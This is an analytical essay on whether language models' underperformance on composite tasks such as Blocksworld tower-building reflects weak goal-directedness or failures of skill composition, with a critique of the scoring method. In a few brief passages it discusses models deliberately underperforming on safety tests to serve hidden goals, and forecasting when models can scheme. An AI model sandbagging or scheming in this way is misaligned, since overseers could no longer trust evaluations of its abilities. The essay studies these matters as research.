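# Skill composition as a confound when language models underperform on composite tasks

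## Why one shortfall has two explanations

A large language model can be good at finding information, reasoning about it, and acting on the result when each is a separate task, yet do badly when one task requires all three. One explanation is that the model has the abilities it needs but doesn't fully use them, which researchers call weak goal-directedness. Another is that combining abilities is itself an ability, and the model isn't good enough at it. Both explanations predict the same low score, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

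For example, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a text-based world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. Models measure a block with a command that returns its true height plus random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of that height. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and averaging four readings halves the error. Most models took repeated readings and did reasonably well when asked only for the height of one block. When they had to estimate heights as the first step in building a tower, the same models took fewer readings per block and mostly failed to arrange the blocks optimally, even though the measuring command was unchanged.

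A composite task, such as building the tower, requires a solver to complete several subtasks and combine the results. A subtask is a part that an examiner can set and score on its own, such as estimating one block's height, and a subskill is the ability that a subtask tests. Skill composition is using several subskills together to solve the composite task. For the tower, it includes keeping track of the height estimates, comparing them, and stacking the blocks chosen from that comparison.

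A model's shortfall on a composite task is its predicted score minus its actual score. The predicted score is what the model would get if it used its measured subskills fully and combined them without loss. Suppose a task has two independent steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time when tested on it alone. The predicted score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the model solves 60% of the composite tasks, the shortfall is 21 percentage points. A model with weak subskills will do badly on the composite task but may show no shortfall, because its predicted score was also low.

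Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish propensities, which are tendencies, from capabilities. In their account, more of a capability never hurts performance, whereas too much of a propensity can do as much damage as too little. One of their examples is a system that could assign staff to jobs optimally but assigns them badly because it has a bias about age or gender. They also complain that existing tests of propensities often mix them up with capabilities when the test situations differ in difficulty, which is more or less the problem with the blocks.

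### The inference and the premise it leaves out

The argument from a shortfall to weak goal-directedness goes like this:

1. The model has each subskill, because it does well on each subtask alone.
2. The composite task needs only these subskills.
3. The model scores lower on the composite task than its subtask scores predict.
4. Therefore the model does not fully apply what it can do.

The argument is better than the cruder habit of treating any bad score as a sign of low motivation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are sceptical that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they do insist that a measure should separate being directed toward a goal from having the capacity to reach it. They grant that a method which first estimates capabilities, and then asks how willingly the model uses them, could in theory avoid some of the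 absurd results that simpler definitions give. (One of their test cases is a stone that "craves" cheese: it cannot move, so its behaviour is trivially the best available to it.)

The trouble sits in step 2. "Only these subskills" is true if joining the subskills costs nothing, and the subtask tests do not check that, since each of them tests one part with the joins removed. A crude formula makes the gap visible:

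actual score = predicted score × *j* × *a*

Here *j* is the share of performance that survives the joining, and *a* is the share of its ability that the model applies. In the example above, 60% divided by 81% is about 0.74, so *j* × *a* = 0.74. That fits a model that joins perfectly and applies 74% of its ability. It fits equally well a model that applies everything and loses 26% in the joining, or one with both numbers at 0.86. The inference sets *j* to 1 and assigns the whole loss to *a*. (Real models need not obey a product this tidy, but a messier relation would make the two quantities harder to separate.)

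Everitt and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They explicitly assume that how the subtasks combine is clear to the model, because otherwise a poor result may reflect weak planning. From the logs, they report that the models nearly always had the right idea, though the researchers had to add a hint in three of the four composite tasks that a first guess might not be the best one. This check covers whether the models knew the plan, but not whether they could carry it out, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue is a separate matter in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then named words whose values the models had to look up and add to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the knowledge needed. Models were much more accurate at looking up alone, and at adding alone,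 than at doing both together.

The composition explanation says that the model uses its full ability but cannot reliably combine the parts. Two studies of quite different tasks provide evidence that this happens. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark whose questions each combine one commonsense step with one arithmetic step, reports that models usually solve both steps separately, and puts the average compositionality gap (failure on the whole despite success on the parts) at 29%. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which open-source models saw examples of simple tasks and then attempted tasks that combined them. The examples sometimes made performance worse, because the models had trouble identifying the relevant skills and putting them together.

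The word "recognising" makes the blocks harder to interpret. If noticing that a subskill is needed is part of skill composition, then a drop in readings per block could be a composition failure rather than slackness. The model has to notice for itself that a tower task calls for repeated measurement, whereas this is nearly explicit in a prompt solely about one block's height. A defender of the goal-directedness explanation would answer that a model is weakly goal-directed if it recognises the need for another reading and can take one, but doesn't. That seems right, but the score doesn't measure whether the model recognised the need.

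The same difficulty arises in tasks that don't involve blocks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) name capability as a general confounder for behavioural measures of goal-directedness, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. They studied an agent finding its way through a grid and chose to let it see the whole grid at once. Models that saw only part of the grid, including frontier models, kept backtracking needlessly, and the researchers could not easily tell whether the models lacked the ability or had lapsed in pursuing the goal.

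### Other things that lower a composite score

Weak goal-directedness and weak composition are the main candidates, but several other causes can produce a shortfall or the appearance of one.

Small errors accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and it never corrects itself, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% per step, that is about 90% for ten steps and 50% for sixty-nine. *LEAD* (2026) describes such a decline on long puzzles whose individual steps are simple. Accumulation at a constant rate should not create a shortfall if the examiner has multiplied the errors into the predicted score, as in the 81% above. It can create one if the error rate rises during the task. Sinha and colleagues found such a rise. The more wrong answers they planted in the record of a model's earlier turns,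 the worse the model did later on. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason in writing before they answer were not affected. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives a practical example in which a database query is missing a filter and later steps reuse the error as if it were correct.

Long context is a separate cause. A model may do worse because it has more text to process, whatever the text contains. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect by giving models an error-free history. At the hundredth turn, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) had hardly declined. Everitt and colleagues also tested for the effect in Google's Gemini models and concluded that it did not fully explain those models' shortfalls.

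A model may fail a task because it misunderstands it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording. Prompt format and limits on output can likewise make a language model fail a task it has the capacity to do.

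A model may also underperform deliberately. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with goals of its own could fail a safety-relevant test when failing serves those goals. Such a system would look weakly directed toward the stated goal while being strongly directed toward another. Everitt and colleagues raise a milder version, which is probably more common, about their own results. Developers may have trained a model to keep its output short and finish promptly, which would discourage it from measuring a block ten times.

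Finally, the scoring may be wrong. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 33–48% of families of mathematics problems, depending on the model, as ones where the model could do the steps but still fail the whole problem. A review then attributed 22–29% of those cases to faults in the checking or the format, such as a correct answer that the grading program could not read. Most of the cases remained after the correction, but the uncorrected figure overstated how often the models failed.

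### What depends on the answer

The two main explanations call for different fixes. If a model is holding back, a developer could tell it that the result matters or reward persistence in training. If it cannot combine the parts of a task, telling it to try harder should do little. It would be more useful to train it on combined tasks, or to use software that gives it one subtask at a time and combines the results. A developer who picks the wrong explanation could train a model to be more persistent when it was already trying as hard as it could, which might increase the risk that it pursues goals too single-mindedly.

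The two explanations also lead to different forecasts for what happens if composition improves, through better training or larger models. The shortfall closes if poor composition was the cause, and a model that had seemed half-hearted starts completing long tasks with no change in its propensities. If weak goal-directedness was the cause, the shortfall stays roughly the same, and the model still has unused ability that a change in motivation could release. The improvement on long tasks could come quickly. Under the simple assumptions behind *p*^*t*, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, from about 69 steps to about 138.

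Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could use a measure of goal-directedness in training to make agents more autonomous, or monitor it for safety, since excessive goal-directedness is a precondition for an AI system to use unsafe means toward a long-term end. Both uses depend on the measure tracking propensity. If it partly tracks the ability to combine skills, it will rise as models improve at combining them, and safety monitoring will wrongly show those models becoming more goal-directed.

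### One forward pass and a written solution

How well a model composes skills depends heavily on whether it is allowed to write out its working. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token in a forward pass, which is a single run through the network's fixed number of layers. If the model must answer immediately, it has to find, hold and combine all the intermediate results inside the network. Researchers call this latent composition.

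Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each token becomes input to later forward passes, so later steps can use the intermediate results the model has written, and the computation can continue as long as the model keeps writing. Developers train "reasoning" or "thinking" models, largely by reinforcement learning, to produce such text at length.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many dictionary entries a model could look up and add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. When they required an immediate answer, even the largest models they tried, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed no more than six. Prompting models to write out their working raised the number considerably. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, got past 100, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. A network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel within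 one pass, so six is not a fundamental limit. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, which theory suggests are harder to multiply in parallel. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two.

A shortfall on questions that demand an immediate answer is therefore poor evidence of weak goal-directedness, because the model can combine only so much without writing out its steps. Written reasoning relaxes that limit, but the model can still combine steps incorrectly, and the gap in *AgentCoMa* was as large for reasoning models as for ordinary ones. Written reasoning also makes the shortfall ambiguous again, because the amount a model writes is both a kind of effort, meaning observable work spent on the task, and the means by which the model composes. A short chain of thought that drops an intermediate result could come from a model that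 stopped early or from one that did not recognize what it still needed.

In the block experiments, the models could reason in writing before every action, so the limits of a single forward pass cannot alone explain the poor towers. If composition explains them, the models must have failed to combine their skills correctly across many written steps.

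## How the Blocksworld experiments infer weak goal-directedness

To claim that a model built a worse tower than it could have, a researcher needs to estimate how good a tower it could have built. Everitt and colleagues do this by testing each subskill alone and then simulating an agent that uses all of the subskills fully. Where the real model does worse than the simulated agent, they attribute the difference to weak goal-directedness. The strength of that inference depends mostly on the simulation, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

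### The formula

They score goal-directedness (GD) as follows:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

An agent's return is the reward it collects, averaged over many runs. In these tasks, the reward is the height of a tower in centimetres. The random return is the return of an agent that picks its actions at random. The full-use return is the best return that any agent with the model's capabilities could achieve, so it is the same as the predicted score.

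A GD of 0 means the model did no better than chance, a negative value means it did worse than chance, and a GD of 1 means it did as well as its capabilities allow. The researchers would treat a value above 1 as a sign that they had misjudged the model's capabilities, because a model shouldn't be able to outperform its own full ability.

The full-use return distinguishes GD from an ordinary test score, since a model with weak subskills can still score 1. Everitt and colleagues complain that earlier work on AI often equated goal-directedness with performance.

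The formula is equivalent to GD = 1 − shortfall / (full-use return − random return), so GD is the shortfall on a different scale. The rescaling makes models and tasks easier to compare, but it adds no information about why a model fell short.

### Four tasks and five subtasks

Blocksworld is a toy environment that AI researchers have long used for planning problems. In this text-only version, a model reasons in writing and then issues one command, such as picking up, stacking or measuring a block. The environment returns the result, and the model continues. Each problem has three to five blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 cm, and measurements are subject to the 10% noise. There are four composite tasks.

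| Composite task | What the model has to do | Subtasks behind the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Height Estimation |
| Cognitive Effort | Starting from known heights, name the split of all the blocks into two towers that makes the lower tower as high as possible | Generate, Evaluate and Select Configurations |
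| Plan and Execute | Find that split from known heights and build it | The same three, plus Execution |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, find the split and build it | All five |

The two tasks that involve building a split also include disturbances. On each action, the environment has a 20% chance of carrying out a random action instead and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply.

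In Height Estimation, the model estimates the height of one block, and the researchers record the error. In Generate Configurations, it lists every way to split the blocks into two towers (three ways with three blocks, seven with four and fifteen with five). In Evaluate Configurations, it works out the height of the lower tower in one split. In Select Configuration, it gets a list of the splits with their heights and chooses the best. In Execution, it gets a split and has to build it, with the same disturbances. For Select Configuration and Execution, the researchers count how many blocks would have to change towers to make the model's answer correct.

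In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models, which were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask with 30 random seeds (sets of starting conditions) for each number of blocks. The researchers excluded attempts that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, and excluded a model from any task it failed to understand. These exclusions were rare for the larger and newer models, but for the smaller ones they may have removed some of the runs in which a failure to combine the parts would have been easiest to see.

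### Simulating full use

For Information Gathering, the simulation repeats the following steps 10,000 times. The numbers are invented.

1. Take a real run, with its true block heights and the height of the tower the model built. Say the blocks are 9.6, 9.0, 8.7 and 6.1 cm, and the model stacked the second and third for a tower of 17.7 cm.
2. For each block, draw one of the errors that the model made in Height Estimation and add it to the true height. With errors of −0.2, −0.4, +0.3 and +0.2, the estimates are 9.4, 8.6, 9.0 and 6.3 cm.
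3. Pick the two blocks that seem tallest. Here those are the first and third, although the second is really taller than the third.
4. Record the true height of that pair, 18.3 cm. This is the full-use result. The best possible tower was 18.6 cm.
5. Pick two blocks at random and record their true height as the baseline. The second and fourth would give 15.1 cm.

The formula uses the averages of the three recorded heights. Since all three come from the same blocks, a run with unusually tall blocks raises them together and doesn't make the model look better than it is.

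In an invented example with four blocks, the range of heights means that a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose that an agent making full use of the model's measuring ability would average 16.8 cm, and that the model actually averages 16.35 cm. Its GD is (16.35 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 1.35 / 1.8 = 0.75. Measured against a perfect builder, it would score only 1.35 / 2, or about 0.68, so correcting for imperfect measuring raises its score. The model seems to leave a quarter of its ability unused, but its towers average only 0.45 cm shorter than predicted.

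The other simulations follow the same pattern with more steps. For Cognitive Effort, the program samples how many splits the model listed in Generate Configurations and creates that many at random. It adds an evaluation error to the height of each split, picks the one that looks best after these errors, and then moves blocks between the towers according to a selection error. Plan and Execute adds an execution error at the end, and Combined adds height errors at the beginning.

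A commenter on *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the work (GDM stands for Google DeepMind), could not see how the researchers had calculated a score for Information Gathering, since it seems to have only one subtask. The score can be calculated because the program does everything else itself. It compares the estimates without mistakes, remembers which block is which and stacks the right pair every time. If a real model estimates each height well but then mixes up two blocks, its GD falls. Such mistakes are probably rare with a two-block tower, but the longer tasks offer more opportunities for them, and their simulations also pass each result to the next step without loss.

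### Where the models fell short

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly below 1 on Information Gathering and Combined, but the differences were too small for Everitt and colleagues to be certain. Most of the other models fell further short on at least some tasks.

Several models reached full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort, which also requires a model to combine subskills: it has to generate splits, work out their heights and choose between them. Those models did this with no measurable loss, so they can't have had the general inability to combine skills that a simple version of the composition explanation assumes. The combination is easy, though, because the prompt gives the block heights, there are at most fifteen splits, and a model can list them all and pick the best.

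Performance fell most where a model had to measure. If models skimp on work, we would expect them to do so on repeated measurement, since it is the most tedious part of the task. But measuring also requires a model to decide for itself how much to use a subskill, and then carry several uncertain numbers into a later decision. The pattern of losses is therefore some evidence of weak effort, but it doesn't rule out a problem with composition.

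Plan and Execute produced a different pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the task imperfectly but had very high GD, because they built their towers about as well within the task as in the Execution subtask alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at Execution alone but did no better than the other models on the whole task, which lowered their GD. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether the first two models become less "impatient" when a subtask comes at the end of the composite task. That doesn't explain the GPT-4 models' lower GD, since Execution came at the end for them too.

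Composition is a fairly natural explanation for these results. In the Execution subtask, the prompt names the towers to build, whereas in Plan and Execute the model has to keep track of a target it chose itself. In both tasks, the environment sometimes moves the wrong block and inserts encyclopedia text, so these disturbances alone can't explain the difference. The model could be losing track of its target, or it could be choosing the target carelessly, since Plan and Execute also includes the planning. The scores don't distinguish these possibilities.

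The researchers also found that the models ranked in roughly the same order by goal-directedness on all four tasks. A separate test of whether models rebuild a fallen tower gave a similar order, except for the Gemini models. They take this to suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model, somewhat independent of the task. They support this by showing that the order has little to do with how well the models did on the tasks or subtasks.

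The consistency is evidence that GD measures something stable, but it may not be motivation. If some models combine skills better than others, the models would also rank similarly from task to task, and that ranking need not match their ranking on isolated subtasks. The tasks also overlap. Three of the four require finding the best split and two require measuring blocks, so a single weakness can lower a model's score on several tasks. Everitt and colleagues accept that they would need hundreds of tasks across tens of domains to establish goal-directedness as a robust construct.

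### Fewer readings per block

The most direct evidence of slackness is that models take fewer readings per block when measurement is part of a larger task. The drop was significant for every model and varied little with the larger task. In one run of Combined, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then continued without doing so.

Taking fewer readings when building a tower does not necessarily mean the agent is putting less effort toward the goal. Height Estimation rewards any extra accuracy, while a tower builder only needs enough to choose the right blocks. Suppose two blocks are 9 cm and 8 cm tall. With one reading of each, noise puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time, and with four readings of each, about 5%. A 5.5 cm block would look taller than the 9 cm block only about once in 2,000 comparisons, even with one reading of each. If the task is to stack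 the two tallest blocks, a sensible agent measures the clearly short ones once and spends its remaining readings on the blocks that are close in height.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did roughly this in one Information Gathering run. It measured all four blocks once, noted that two seemed tallest, took three more readings of each of those, and built the best possible tower. It averaged 2.5 readings per block, compared with three to five in the paper's sample Height Estimation runs. Comparing only the averages would make this successful run look like a drop in effort.

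The same reasoning partly applies to Combined. With three blocks, the best split always leaves the tallest block on its own, because any two blocks together reach at least 10 cm. With four, it always pairs the tallest with the shortest. In both cases the model needs to know how some blocks rank by height but can ignore their exact heights. The exact heights only start to matter much with five blocks.

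Everitt and colleagues anticipate the objection. They say that taking fewer measurements might have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not. This is a good reply to the claim that all the models measured efficiently, but it is weaker than it seems because even an agent that measures every block several times will sometimes pick the wrong pair. The simulated agent is a better comparison, since its estimates contain the errors a model would make if it measured as it did in Height Estimation. Most models did worse than that agent on Information Gathering, so measuring less probably did reduce the height they achieved.

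The number of readings hardly varied between tasks, which also counts against the idea that the models were measuring efficiently. An agent that matched the number of readings to the precision it needed should change that number when the task changes. The models seem to have had something more like a general habit of measuring less when there was other work to do.

Repeated commands also distort the averages. The researchers report that weaker models sometimes got stuck in Height Estimation, issuing the same command in a loop. These loops inflate the average for the isolated subtask and so exaggerate the drop when measurement becomes part of a larger task. The researchers used the mean to show this drop, although for another comparison they used the median, which a few very long runs barely affect. Loops can't easily explain why every model showed the drop, including the stronger ones, but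 they make its size hard to trust for the weaker models.

### What the researchers assume

The most important assumption is that a model can plan how to combine the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues base this assumption mainly on the models' written reasoning, but the prompts also support it.

For the tasks that involve splitting the blocks, the prompts describe the problem as NP-complete (roughly, no one knows a method that reliably avoids a huge search as the problem grows) and add that the model effectively needs to assess all possible configurations. The prompts for the measuring tasks include a sentence, also used in Height Estimation, saying that a model can take multiple measurements to get a better idea of the true height. They also say that there is no limit on measurements. This makes it harder to argue that the models didn't know repeated readings would help. They still had to work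 out how much accuracy the tower needed and which blocks to measure again.

The researchers also assume that a short subtask demands less goal-directedness than a long composite task. Otherwise, a subtask score would not measure the model's ability. If a model takes two readings of a block when it could usefully take ten, the simulation treats its poor estimate as a limit on its ability. The simulation then predicts worse towers, which raises the model's GD. A model that made equally little effort on the subtasks and the composite task could therefore score close to 1.

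They defend this assumption by arguing that if it were false, models would either be fully goal-directed or lose performance because of long context. Neither was generally true. Their evidence on long context is the Gemini test, in which they took the models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. But this defence omits a third possibility, that a model loses performance when it has to combine the subtasks itself. That could cause a shortfall even if the model were no more goal-directed on subtasks than on composite tasks.

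The analysis uses Height Estimation in two ways, which makes this worry more than theoretical. It treats a model's errors on the task as a measure of capability, and the number of readings the model takes as an alternative measure of goal-directedness, by analogy with tests of how long a person persists as the reward for continuing shrinks. The median number of readings put the models in nearly the same order as GD did, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the exception. This agreement gives some support to the idea of a general trait of persistence, but it also implies that Height Estimation scores partly reflect persistence, and to that extent they aren't a clean measure of capability. The resulting error makes the less persistent models look more goal-directed than they are, so it can't have created the shortfalls, but it does distort their size.

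A more modest assumption concerns how to divide up a task. A model may show no shortfall under one division and a large one under another, so a score of 1 does not establish that it is fully goal-directed. For tasks with no natural division, Everitt and colleagues assume that goal-directedness is a general trait, so that results from the Blocksworld experiments carry over.

Finally, GD covers only the goal in the prompt and assigns no penalty to taking readings, so a model trained to be brief can look weakly goal-directed while making a reasonable trade-off. Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that behavioural measures depend on hidden assumptions in how researchers define goals and agents. Here the assumption is explicit, and the Blocksworld researchers reply that people and animals also trade a stated goal against background ones such as saving energy. They still think it is useful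 to know how motivated a model is to pursue the goal it has been given. That's fair, but a low GD would not necessarily show a lack of drive.

### Near-perfect scores and the missing newer models

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, raises two objections in *GDM paper*. One is that the test is mostly saturated, meaning that the best models already score too close to the maximum for it to register further improvement. By his reading, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95%, and even GPT-4 scores over 70%. He had hoped that researchers could use such a measure to forecast when models become capable of scheming, which means secretly working toward goals of their own. They can't do this with a test that would barely separate a future model from Claude 3.7. (He also suspects that scheming takes a different kind of goal-directedness, closer to reasoning about means and ends.)

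Everitt and colleagues stress that most models score below 1, while Kwa stresses that the best ones barely do. Both are right about the numbers. The two strongest models had almost no shortfall to explain, so the choice between weak effort and weak skill composition as the explanation mainly concerns the other six. Longer and harder tasks might expose shortfalls in the strongest models too, but longer tasks also require more combining of skills, so scores could fall further for reasons unrelated to motivation.

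He also objects that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks, with a mathematical rule for predicting performance on the whole task from performance on the parts. Stacking blocks has such a rule, but writing a good market report doesn't, even if one can test a model's research, arithmetic and prose separately. Kwa still thinks the measure could help reveal when a model isn't trying on a test or is deliberately underperforming. Used this way, it would raise some false alarms, because a model can try and still combine its skills poorly.

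The experiments also leave out reasoning models. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. The omission matters because reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones at keeping running totals, the task Sinha and colleagues used to test execution. If weak composition caused much of the shortfall in Blocksworld, one would most expect it to shrink in reasoning models.

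No one appears to have published a replication on models from 2026. The nearest follow-up from that year is the grid study by Arghal and colleagues, who used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that reasons before it acts. They compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew and the walls became denser. The study did not adjust for the model's capabilities on each grid, so this decline can't be converted into a GD score.

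In one of its variants, which resembles a small composite task, the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key. These mistakes don't look like a lack of effort, since the model did extra work that the task no longer required.

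## What mastered subskills predict, and whether composing belongs in the prediction

Everitt and colleagues could simulate full use of a model's subskills because even a badly chosen tower has a height that can be scored. Many composite tasks are instead marked right or wrong, and success on them is usually predicted by multiplying the success rates of the parts. If a task needs five subskills and a model gets each right 95% of the time, it should get all five right 0.95^5 of the time, or 77%. With ten subskills, the figure is 60%.

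If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, a model that scores 95% on each of five subskills, which most people would call mastery, should score about 77% (0.95^5) on a task that uses each subskill once. This prediction assumes the model combines the subskills perfectly, so a score of 77% does not by itself show a failure to compose. The drop is larger if the task uses a subskill more than once, because each use is another chance to fail. Five subskills used three times each give 0.95^15, or 46%.

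The same arithmetic complicates definitions of capability that use a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as reliably solvable when the model's probability of success reaches a set threshold, so that lucky guesses don't count as capability. If the threshold is 95%, a model that scores exactly 95% on each of five subtasks counts as capable of each one but not of the whole task. To reach 95% overall, it would need about 99% on each subtask. A finding that a model can do each step but not the task may therefore only reflect the use of one threshold for both.

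### When errors are not independent

Multiplying the subskills' success rates is correct only if failing at one subskill makes failing at another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the rates only fix a range. Imagine 100 composite tasks that each need five subskills, with each subskill failing on five of the tasks. The model scores 75% if the failures all fall on different tasks, since 25 tasks then fail, and 95% if they all fall on the same five. Any score in between is also possible. For ten subskills at 95%, the range is 50% to 95%.

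For five subskills at 95% each, the product is 77%, close to the bottom of the possible range, so it can be too low by about 18 points but too high by only about two. It is more likely to be too low, since some tasks are harder than others in every respect and mistakes will tend to cluster on them. Suppose a model never errs on nine tasks out of ten, while on the tenth each subskill has a 50% chance of working. Each subskill still averages 95%, but the model should complete 90% of the composite tasks. If it actually completes 77%, there is no shortfall against the product, even though the model failed about one in seven of the tasks it should have completed.

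An unlucky pattern of errors can't explain a score below the bottom of the range. Sampling noise aside, either some subskill works less well inside the composite task than alone, or the model fails to combine the results.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained soft prompts, small blocks of learned input vectors that each made an otherwise unchanged language model perform one operation. In one set of tests, the operations were edits to a name or a total in a record. The researchers kept only pairs of skills that each reached at least 90% accuracy alone, so the product of the two accuracies was at least 81%, and the lower limit on both skills succeeding was at least 80%. When the model had to apply both skills in a single call, average accuracy was 7.6% on the best of three models. When it applied them in separate calls, with the second skill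 applied to the first's written output, accuracy was 99% or more.

In a companion set of tests on strings of digits, the researchers compared accuracy on the combined task with the product of the accuracies on the two separate tasks. They acknowledge that their significance test ignores the dependence between single and combined runs on the same inputs. This hardly matters with a gap this large, but it would matter a good deal for a five-part task with a shortfall of ten points.

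An examiner can avoid the independence assumption by measuring how often each step succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of completing a whole task always equals the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was right, and so on.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines three success rates for a step. Natural capability is the rate with no help, intrinsic capability is the rate when the examiner supplies correct prerequisites, and resilience capability is the rate when the examiner supplies false ones. Intrinsic capability is the closest to the rate to use in the product, but it isn't quite the same because it includes hard tasks where the model would have failed an earlier step without help. If the later steps of those tasks are also hard, they lower the average.

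Resilience matters because multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that any mistake fails the whole task. If a model catches and repairs half its errors, its effective rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the predicted score rises from 77% to 88%. Everitt and colleagues note that a larger task may give a model more time to notice a fixable mistake in one part while it works on another. Subtask tests that end as soon as the model answers won't measure this ability to recover, so the prediction will be too low.

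### Lucky answers in the selected set

Some experiments don't multiply subskill accuracies. The experimenter asks each sub-question once, keeps the composite questions whose sub-questions the model answered correctly, and treats any failure on those as a failure to combine the subskills. This in effect predicts a score of 100%, which is too high because some of the correct answers were lucky.

Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of a set of multiple-choice sub-questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It gets 70% right, including 10% by luck, so one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. If the examiner repeats only the sub-questions the model got right, it will get about 89% of them right again. If each composite question needs two of those answers, the model should get about 80% of the composite questions right. The examiner would then record a compositionality gap of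 about 20%, even though the model combines answers perfectly and performs at full effort.

Repeated sampling shrinks this effect quickly. If the examiner asks each sub-question three times and keeps only those answered correctly every time, a sub-question the model guesses on passes one time in 64. Guesses then make up about 1% of the selected answers, and the expected score on the composite questions rises above 98%.

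Real models are neither certain nor guessing on many questions. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will get it right three times in a row about half the time. To be 95% confident that the model's success rate on a single question is at least 95%, an examiner would need 59 correct answers out of 59. The examiner can collect fewer answers by using one batch to choose the questions and a fresh batch to estimate how often the model gets the chosen ones right. Some questions that the model got right by luck will remain in the set, but they lower the success rates in the fresh batch and therefore the predicted score.

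A model that always outputs its most probable next token gives the same answer every time, so asking it the identical question three times adds no information. If that answer is a guess, it may change in the composite question, which is a different prompt. Rewording the sub-question at each repeat is better. It also fits the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which requires a capability to survive minor changes in the query and the prompt.

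Repeated sampling doesn't detect answers that are reliably right for the wrong reason. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model will be right every time without doing any addition. More realistically, a model that has memorised the answer to a sub-question will pass any number of repeats but may still fail when the composite task requires the same operation on different inputs. The examiner would then attribute the failure to composition, when in fact the model never had the subskill. Changing the numbers in the sub-question exposes the memorisation.

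Single failures are weak evidence as well. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model can miss an item because of an unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in reading its answer. The paper therefore defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar samples. A shortfall should also be judged across similar samples. If a model passes the subtasks but repeatedly fails to build five-block towers, those failures need an explanation.

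### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose an examiner has done all this and trusts a predicted score of 77%, but the model scores 58%. These scores determine only the product of the joining factor *j* and the effort factor *a*, which is 58 / 77, or about 0.75. Each row below fits the scores equally well. The last two columns give the expected score if one of the two losses were removed and the other stayed the same.

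| Joining (*j*) | Effort (*a*) | Score now | With full effort | With perfect joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 58% | 77% | 58% |
| 0.94 | 0.80 | 58% | 73% | 62% |
| 0.87 | 0.87 | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 58% | 62% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 58% | 58% | 77% |

Testing the same model on more tasks of the same kind would make the 0.75 estimate more precise but would not narrow the choice of row. Only an experiment that changes one factor while holding the other fixed can do that.

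Even the 0.75 is uncertain. If we don't assume the subskills are independent, the predicted score could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, which puts the product of the two factors between 0.77 and 0.61. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the examiner estimated each subskill rate from 100 trials, the predicted 77% has a margin of roughly eight points either way, even before anyone runs the composite task.

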